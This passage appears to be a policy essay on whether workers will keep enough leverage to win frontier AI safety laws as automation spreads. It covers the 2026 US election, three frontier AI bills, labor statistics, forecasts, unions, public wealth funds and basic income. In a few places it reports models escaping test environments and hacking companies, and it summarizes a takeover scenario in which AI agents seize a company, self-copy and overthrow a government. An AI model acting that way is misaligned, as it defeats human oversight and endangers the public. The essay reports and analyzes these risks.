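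This supports the first hypothesis somewhat. Voters who fear for their jobs can elect people who will regulate AI even if AI isn't their top issue. But those politicians can choose which kind of regulation to offer, and Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over it. They also expect voters to judge the new Congress by whether its AI policies improve daily life. Voters would easily notice lower electricity bills, but they wouldn't notice that a rule had prevented a catastrophe.

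The election also took place before mass job loss, so it can only show how people vote when they're worried about AI but mostly still have wages. That may be when they are most willing to think about other dangers. If a third of voters had already lost their incomes, the campaign might have been almost entirely about money.

### What the frontier AI bills owe to voters

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

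| Bill | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set binding safety standards, make developers liable for unintended actions by their models, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Leave out binding federal safety standards |

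These are the kind of frontier safety rules that the worry is about, and politicians proposed them while employers still needed most people. But the sponsors' stated reasons have little to do with jobs, and none of them mentions unemployment in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, points to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Don Beyer, also a Democrat, cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, says companies should show they have prepared properly before their systems go into wide use.

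Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act, gave similar reasons before the election. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he mentions economic disruption in passing but writes mainly about experts' warnings and researchers losing control of AI agents.

The timing also suggests that incidents mattered more than jobs. In July, after a hack by a rogue model, members of the House proposed a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The original FRONTIER Act also dates from July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, consumer, family and AI safety groups urged the Senate to adopt binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They based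 their case on that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

An incident can persuade the public that a technology is dangerous without anyone losing a job to it. The United States passed its 1962 drug law, for example, after thalidomide made it obvious how dangerous a drug could be.

Politicians don't always give electoral reasons for their bills, so voters may have had more influence than these statements suggest. According to Hashim and colleagues, Lori Trahan, who sponsors the revised FRONTIER Act, has argued that voters want protection from AI and that Democrats should provide it before the next presidential election. That is fairly direct evidence that she feels pressure from voters, but we can't tell from it whether they mainly want to protect their jobs, their children or their lives.

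The bills' treatment of state laws may better reflect the election's influence. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years, and their July bill still aimed to replace varied state rules with national standards. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. After the election, Hashim had predicted that Democrats would concede less on this because their large majorities gave them less need to compromise. However, the groups that wrote to the Senate had already demanded in September that Congress leave stronger state laws in place, and Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

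The election probably improved the bills' chances more than it inspired them. Hashim expects a strong law to pass in the first few months of 2027. With 55 or 56 senators, Democrats would still need four or five Republicans to get past a filibuster, and President Trump would have to sign the bill. If he vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him, so even after a landslide, angry voters might have to wait for the next presidential election.

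## Will mass job loss come before the most dangerous AI?

By the next American presidential election, in November 2028, AI might have put millions of people out of work, or companies might have built systems that nobody can control, or both. The worry that workers will lose the leverage to demand AI safety depends on which happens first.

### Three orders of events

The worry depends on mass job loss coming years before the most dangerous AI. In that case, most workers would have lost the power to strike, and many unions would have lost their dues, by the time governments had to decide whether to let companies build systems capable of taking over. But people would also have had years to see what AI could do, and could have demanded safety rules for frontier AI while employers still needed most workers.

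Job loss and dangerous AI could also arrive within a year or two of each other. Governments would have to provide incomes for tens of millions of people while dealing with AI that experts couldn't control. Workers would start with real leverage but lose it month by month, and they would probably use much of it to ask for money. Society would have little time to build new unions or regulators, so it would depend heavily on the existing ones.

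Dangerous AI could instead come first, while most people still have jobs. They would keep their leverage, so the original worry would be mistaken, but they might have too little time or reason to use it. The West Virginia miners were unusually quick, and they still needed almost four months after the Farmington explosion to win a state law. The federal law took just over thirteen months. The miners were also protecting their own lungs, whereas an office worker with a secure job has much less reason to give up wages over a model that an AI company is still testing.

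Dangerous AI may also arrive in stages. If the first system that could cause a catastrophe appeared in 2028 and employers needed most people until 2045, the public would have leverage over the first frontier safety rules but much less over later ones.

### The labor market at the end of 2026

Mass job loss hasn't started. US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). But it fell only because about 178,000 people left the labor force, and employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Still, the economist Dean Baker points out in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months. With almost no net immigration, he says, that is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising.

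The unemployment rate counts only people without a job who are looking for one, so it could miss those whom AI had pushed out of work for good. If they stopped looking, the participation rate, which is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, would fall. It was 61.8% in November, down from 62.6% in January 2025. Retirement and low immigration could explain much of this noticeable drop. Together, the two rates mean that about 59 of every 100 people aged 16 and over had a job. Most of the others were retired, studying, ill or caring for someone.

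The clearest sign of job loss is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

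Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. This could reduce workers' leverage without anyone noticing much, because people who never get a first job, unlike those who lose one in a mass layoff, have no company to blame and no former colleagues to organize with.

It isn't clear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say themselves that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. Other researchers have found reasons for doubt:

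- Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it had no clear link to whether their employers had adopted AI, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change this.
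- Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations across the American workforce had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Stanford study. If graduates who can't get programming jobs work in shops instead, employment in programming can fall without unemployment rising.

All of this is far from mass unemployability. Even the young people in the Stanford study can mostly find some kind of work, and employers still want to hire nearly everyone else.

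### Two warnings

In mid-2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. About a year and a half later there is no sign of unemployment on that scale, but the period he gave runs until 2030.

Even 20% unemployment would leave four-fifths of the labor force employed. West Coast dockworkers shut the ports in 1934, when unemployment was even higher. Strikes might be harder to win, but employers would still need most workers. AI would have to eliminate far more jobs than Amodei predicted for the public to lose nearly all its power to strike.

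Paul Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that even the American president could not stop them. Christiano is a safety researcher who once ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

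In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down. These are one expert's judgments, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. But if he is even roughly right, a campaign that moved as fast as the coal miners' could be too slow.

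The two warnings cover much the same years, so if both are right, mass job loss and the most dangerous AI will arrive at about the same time. If Christiano is right but Amodei has predicted job loss too early, the most dangerous AI will arrive while nearly everyone still has a job.

### Forecasts that ask about jobs and AI together

Most forecasts cover either AI or employment, so comparing them means comparing different people with different assumptions. Karger and colleagues asked the same people about both. Their survey included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. They estimated how capable AI would be by 2030, then forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

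In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms any freelance software engineer, paralegal or customer service agent, and it completes years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The surveyed economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that, in that scenario, the median economist expected labor force participation of about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The AI experts expected 60% and 54%. The economists expected unemployment of only about 6%, and they attributed roughly half of the fall in participation by 2050, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

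The survey didn't cover whether such systems would be dangerous, but AI that outdoes human researchers could presumably help someone design a pathogen, and might be hard to control. These forecasters were in effect describing a world where the most dangerous AI arrives while most people still have jobs.

The economists were much less certain than their median forecasts suggest. When Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey. The survey also ended in February 2026, before the hundreds of AI mathematics results and the faster progress at Anthropic that Christiano says changed his view. Those developments make rapid progress more likely, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly employers would respond to it, which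 was the experts' main disagreement.

In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* describes economic scenarios published by Anthropic. In the most extreme one, AI becomes more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. At the tax rates in the earlier example, workers would still supply about 58% of government revenue, down from 71%. Workers would lose a lot of leverage in a few years, but far from all of it.

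In another survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The 69-year difference is better evidence that people answer differently when asked about occupations instead of tasks than that job loss will come long after AI can do the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reports these forecasts, says the second date is later because full automation also requires companies to put the technology to use. But the researchers were asked when machines could do every occupation, and were told to ignore adoption.

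### Why AI could be dangerous before it takes many jobs

A catastrophe could require only one reckless user or one escaped model, while mass job loss would require millions of employers to replace workers. Each employer has to reorganize its work, check that the AI is reliable, and satisfy customers and regulators. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey most often cited slow and uneven adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to noticeably raise productivity.

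Automating physical work adds another delay. A company can copy software in minutes, but someone has to build each robot. Suppose 80 million American jobs require physical work, one robot can replace one worker, and factories make 10 million robots a year. Replacing all those workers would take eight years even if every employer wanted to start immediately. The economists expected work that involves looking after or serving people to last longest. In the rapid scenario, they thought it would employ 57% of the labor force by 2050, while blue-collar work shrank to 8%.

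An AI company can also use a powerful model internally before the model affects anyone else's job. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarizes how Christiano thinks this could go wrong. A group of AI agents working inside a company gains control of it and copies itself onto computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the government. This could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, and it doesn't require other employers to have replaced their staff with AI.

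Employment figures would give little warning of the most dangerous AI. If AI companies automated their own research and dismissed 10,000 people, US unemployment would rise by about 0.006 percentage points. A company that kept its best model to itself because it was too dangerous to release would also delay the job losses that might have alarmed the public.

In that case, the companies' own staff would be the workers best placed to act in time. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

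### What could still put job loss first

AI can replace workers without being dangerous. A model that processes insurance claims or drives a truck may be useless for designing weapons. If frontier progress stalled, companies could spend the next twenty years deploying such models, and mass job loss might come long before an AI takeover was possible.

A long pause could have the same effect. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly up to a year. A pause that short would hardly affect whether mass job loss or the most dangerous AI comes first. But if governments stopped frontier development for ten or fifteen years and let companies keep using existing models, employers would have time to replace more workers with them. The people who had won the pause might then have to defend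 it with much less leverage.

Investors could also force AI companies to replace workers sooner. In These Times cites a calculation by The Economist that AI would need to earn around $3 trillion a year by 2030 to give investors a normal return. That is nearly a fifth of what all American workers are paid. Companies probably couldn't earn that much without using AI to do a lot of the work that people do now. If investors won't wait, companies might have to automate many jobs before they can afford to build the most dangerous systems.

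The article's author, Conor Lynch, thinks a crash is far more likely. A crash could also cause mass unemployment, but most people who lost their jobs would still be employable, and frontier development would probably slow as the money ran out.

### Losing leverage while still employed

Workers may lose leverage well before AI can replace them. In *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (Jacobin, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that employers value automation partly because it weakens workers' bargaining power and makes organizing harder. He mentions allegations by Amazon workers that the company used algorithms to watch them and stifle their organizing.

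Fear of being replaced by AI can weaken workers' bargaining power even if the AI can't do their jobs. Suppose a strike would win each worker improvements worth $5,000, and a worker who lost her job would lose $100,000 before finding another as good. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will replace her for striking, her expected loss is $2,000 and the strike is worth it. If news about AI raises her estimate to 10%, her expected loss is $10,000 and she stays at work.

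AI could also make jobs worse without eliminating them. Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026) argues that employers will use it to reduce the skill that jobs require and hold down pay. There isn't much sign of this yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than cutting base pay. Average hourly wages rose 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7%, but one year's figures can't show that AI was responsible.

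Fear of replacement can also make people organize, as it did among Hollywood's writers and DeepMind's staff. But the writers already had a strong union, and DeepMind's researchers are still very hard to replace. Most workers have neither advantage, so they may be more likely to keep quiet. Voting would be less risky for them, because employers can't see how anyone votes.

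## Which measures would preserve leverage, and not only income?

Someone who earns $3,000 a month and someone who gets $3,000 a month from the government may live equally well. But if both incomes were halved, the worker could stop working, which would hurt her employer, while the other person would have no work to withhold. He could still vote or protest, but the payment itself gives him no leverage over the government.

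Brookings sorts proposals for dealing with AI and jobs into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence how employers use it, "buffers" that strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week or wider sharing of AI's wealth. A buffer could replace all of a worker's lost wages without restoring any of her leverage.

Buffers can also move the problem from companies to the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, because people who live on government payments depend on the government's goodwill. That risk is a good reason to ask what people could still withhold or enforce if nobody needed their work, though not a good reason to leave them without an income.

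### Stronger unions while employers still need people

Unions and their allies mostly want to increase workers' bargaining power now. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups in November 2026, cites limits on surveillance and protections against displacement that unions have already won. It recommends that Congress make bargaining easier through bills such as the PRO Act.

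According to *6 Policies Proved To Increase Union Membership*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that act would hold employers accountable for illegal tactics against unions, require mediation and arbitration to help new unions get a first contract, and end state right-to-work laws. Ending those laws could also give workers more influence in elections, since the laws seem to reduce turnout.

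The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, wants unions to bargain across whole industries. In *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, it asks Congress to remove a federal barrier that keeps states from setting up bargaining over AI between unions and several employers at once. Under current law a union can propose that employers negotiate together but can't insist on it, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains.

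Industry-wide bargaining could solve a problem for AI researchers, who help their employer's rivals if they strike at only one company. If one agreement covered every leading American developer, none would fall behind the others by accepting outside tests, though foreign companies might still gain. But few tech workers belong to a union, and American law generally makes employers bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, not over what they produce. Congress would probably also have to change that rule before a union could insist on bargaining over which models a company trains.

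A 2024 Massachusetts law allows industry-wide bargaining for rideshare drivers. A union that signs up enough drivers can make companies such as Uber and Lyft bargain over terms for every driver in the state. The first union qualified in May 2026, but self-driving cars may replace the drivers before it has had many years to use this power.

Some states and cities have standards boards, on which representatives of workers and employers recommend minimum pay and conditions for an industry. The federal government set up similar committees after 1938, and they raised pay in industries such as clothing and textiles. They disappeared in the late 1940s under a political deal to raise the minimum wage. The Economic Policy Institute warns that gains from industry-wide bargaining can disappear quickly when unions lose their organization and influence.

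Most unions lose members when people lose their jobs. Under the Ghent system, unions help run government-backed unemployment insurance, which gives people a reason to stay in the union when they are out of work. Some studies cited by the Center for American Progress estimate that the system raises the share of workers in unions by more than 20 percentage points.

But a government can weaken this arrangement. Kjellberg and Nergaard (2022), in *Union Density in Norway and Sweden*, show that union membership fell in Sweden after the government changed unemployment insurance between 2007 and 2013. White-collar unions limited their losses by offering members extra income insurance. The changes can't fully explain the decline, because the share of blue-collar workers in unions also fell in Norway, which doesn't have the Ghent system.

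Passing any of these reforms in Congress would itself take leverage. In Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), Lauren McFerran, who leads the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, describes federal progress on workplace AI as "baby steps" and blames companies' large lobbying budgets. The Democrats' victory in November may help, but President Trump would still have to sign a labor bill.

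If employers needed no workers, even a union of all workers couldn't stop production by striking. Stronger bargaining is therefore most useful for winning something more lasting while strikes still work.

### Would workers gain more from leaving the labor market alone?

City Journal's *“Pro-Worker AI” Means Deregulation* argues that rules meant to protect workers make it harder for them to compete with machines. It gives the example of a paralegal in New York who would work for $80,000. Mandatory benefits and payroll taxes add about 40%, so hiring her costs roughly $112,000. Legal AI software costs $14,400 a year for each lawyer who uses it. The software can't yet do everything she does, but as it improves, the firm may decide it would get more from AI than from another paralegal.

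The article proposes reducing payroll taxes, weakening unions, and letting workers give up benefits such as paid family leave. It opposes taxing automation, partly on the grounds that a tax would deprive society of much of what AI could offer.

The income lost by restricting AI could be large. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year if the government restricts AI and 4% if it doesn't. After ten years, national income will be 22% higher with the restrictions and 48% higher without them, so the restrictions will have made it about 18% lower than it could have been. If workers would have received a decent share of the extra growth, they might lose more from the restrictions than they gain by keeping their old jobs. Cheaper labor could also preserve some leverage by keeping more people employed.

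But the savings may not protect a job for long. If the cost of doing the paralegal's work with AI halves every year, it will fall from $112,000 to $80,000 in about six months. Removing every extra cost of employing her would therefore delay her replacement by only that long, and she would have fewer benefits and a weaker union in the meantime. City Journal predicts that AI will create enough new work to prevent mass unemployment in the long run. If that's right, deregulation might help people through the transition, but it wouldn't do much for people whose work had become almost worthless to employers.

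The case against restricting automation also doesn't apply to frontier safety rules, because a government could let employers replace anyone they liked and still require developers to test their most powerful models. A long pause in frontier development would give up much more growth than required testing would, so people would need to believe it prevented a serious danger.

### Owning the machines

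Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, because compensation alone would leave them out of the economy. Shares can give people votes as well as income, so they could vote against a company's directors even without a job.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50% stake in major AI companies, creating a $7 trillion fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money would go toward dividends, housing and other public needs. In one survey, 69% of respondents supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026).

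At that size, the fund wouldn't provide enough to live on. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, it would distribute $280 billion, or about $820 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Its votes could matter more, because a shareholder with half the votes could block decisions that needed a majority, and would need few allies to replace the directors of a company that trained dangerous models.

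Smaller shareholders can sometimes influence a company too. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board after arguing that Exxon's approach to climate change was bad for investors. Large asset managers and public pension funds supported it. Norway's oil fund, which owned about 1% of Tesla, voted against Elon Musk's pay package in 2025, but more than 75% of the votes cast were in favor. Workers' pension funds might find it easier to win other shareholders' support for better safety tests than for a pause that would reduce profits.

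Public ownership could also turn the public against a pause. Kimball (2026) objects in the Washington Examiner op-ed *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. If a pause reduced the value of a $7 trillion fund by a fifth, the loss would be $1.4 trillion, or about $4,100 per American. Every citizen would then face the same conflict of interest as AI researchers who own shares, though on a smaller scale.

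AI companies might like that. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) is more optimistic about government stakes and says critics overlook their "civic dividends." These would probably depend on whether citizens had a say in how the government used its shares.

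If the president appointed the fund's managers, the government would gain leverage over AI companies, but citizens might not gain any over the government. Giving shares directly to citizens could avoid this, but only if citizens kept the shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply because they needed the money, and a few investors gained control of valuable businesses. People who had lost their wages would be under similar pressure to sell, so their shareholder votes would have to be impossible to sell.

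A fund also has to survive changes of government. In the mid-1970s the Swedish union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to union-controlled funds. Business leaders campaigned fiercely against this, and parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983. A center-right government came to power in 1991 and abolished the funds, even though Sweden had some of the strongest unions in the world.

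Cameron (2026) adds in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the oil industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. For example, unlike an oil field, a company that expects to lose half its shares might move or start its next project abroad.

Control over computing power could come closer to replacing the strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests giving each citizen a key to some of it. Suppose these keys control a fifth of all computing power in an economy where human work adds only 1% of output. A strike by every worker would cut output by 1%, but citizens could cut it by about 20% if they all refused to let anyone use their computing power.

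That would give people a great deal of leverage even if nobody needed their work. But anyone who lived by leasing out computing power would lose that income during the strike, as striking workers lose wages. No country has tried this, and the keys would work only if neither the government nor the data center's owner could override them and companies couldn't easily build more computing power outside the system.

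### Basic income as a strike fund

Erik Olin Wright, the sociologist whose model of regulation shows why safety might depend on power, also argued that a basic income would work like a permanent strike fund. If the government paid everyone enough to live on, he reasoned, strikers could stay out much longer.

A striker who gives up $200 a day in wages and gets $50 a day from her union loses $150 a day. A basic income of $1,000 a month, or about $33 a day, wouldn't change that loss, because she would get it whether or not she went on strike. But she could live on $83 a day instead of $50, so she could probably hold out longer. A payment that goes only to people who aren't working would do more, because it would also reduce what she loses by striking. According to the Center for American Progress, Washington, Oregon, New York and New Jersey already pay unemployment benefits to strikers.

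A basic income could plausibly help workers strike more often or win more strikes while employers still need them, but no country has paid everyone enough to live on for long enough to test this. It could also help someone refuse a dangerous job without a union. But a company that can run without its workers can ignore a strike of any length.

The government would also control the strike fund, and could cut it if people used the money to fight its AI policy. The better people could defend the fund politically, the less likely the government would be to cut it.

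### What happened to Alaska's oil dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. Residents don't have to work to get it, and the state has had no personal income tax since 1980. Alaska is therefore a good place to see whether voters can protect a payment when their government barely depends on taxing their wages.

For decades they could. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget, even if the state paid the dividend first. But oil prices fell sharply in 2014, and the state ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The next year the state supreme court ruled that he had the power to do this, although a formula in state law called for a larger payment.

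Walker was running badly in the 2018 election and dropped out shortly before the vote. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend. But the legislature also had to pay for schools and other services, and it usually approved much less than the formula required. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the formula would have given each person more than $3,000.

So voters could punish politicians for cutting the dividend, and they kept some dividend every year, but they couldn't restore the old amount. The fund's principal has been safer than the dividend because Alaska's constitution protects it. Changing the constitution requires a statewide vote, while the legislature and governor decide the dividend each year.

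People who lived entirely on a dividend would presumably fight harder for it than Alaskans, most of whom have other income. But defending a payment is different from demanding safety. In 2020 Alaskans rejected a ballot measure to raise taxes on the state's largest oil fields by about 58% to 42%. Oil companies heavily outspent the measure's supporters, but many voters may also have worried about harming the industry that supported the state.

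### Rules that people could enforce without a job

A frontier safety law passed while people still have leverage could last after they lose it, just as many people who won the vote by threatening unrest kept it after the threat had passed. The law would be more likely to last if people could enforce it themselves and if its regulator didn't need politicians to approve its funding every year.

Independent funding made it harder for Congress to cut off money to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but did little to protect the regulator from a hostile director. When Congress created the bureau in 2010, it allowed the agency to draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of relying on yearly votes in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, told staff to stop nearly all work and declined to request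 more money. That summer Congress almost halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

A right to sue could help when officials won't act. The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets citizens sue polluters who break the law, and the Environmental Protection Agency when it fails to perform a required duty. A plaintiff doesn't need a job, and one person with a lawyer can bring a case. Lawsuits are therefore one of the few forms of leverage that could survive full unemployability largely intact, provided the courts stayed independent and someone paid the lawyers.

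But federal courts require people who sue to show an actual or imminent injury. Someone who fears that a model might cause a catastrophe in two years would probably struggle to do that, and a suit filed after the catastrophe would be too late to prevent it. Congress might partly solve this by copying the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when a company defrauds it, and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. An engineer who knew that her company had faked a safety test could then sue for the penalty it owed the government. AI companies might eventually employ too few people for this to work well, so the law would also need to give outside inspectors access to the models.

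Members of the public could also sit on the regulator's board. The Economic Policy Institute notes that politicians usually appoint the members of state standards boards, so the people who represent workers can change after an election. Choosing some members by lot or direct election would make the board harder for a government to control. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving people more power over the state also makes the state more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. If AI companies' products shaped most of what people read and believed, a board of ordinary citizens might approve whatever those companies wanted.

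A law could make some people indispensable again by requiring licensed human inspectors to approve each frontier model before release. Even if AI could do every other job, developers would need the inspectors' signatures, and the inspectors could refuse to sign. They would have that leverage only while the law remained in force, so the rest of the public would still need a way to stop politicians from repealing it.
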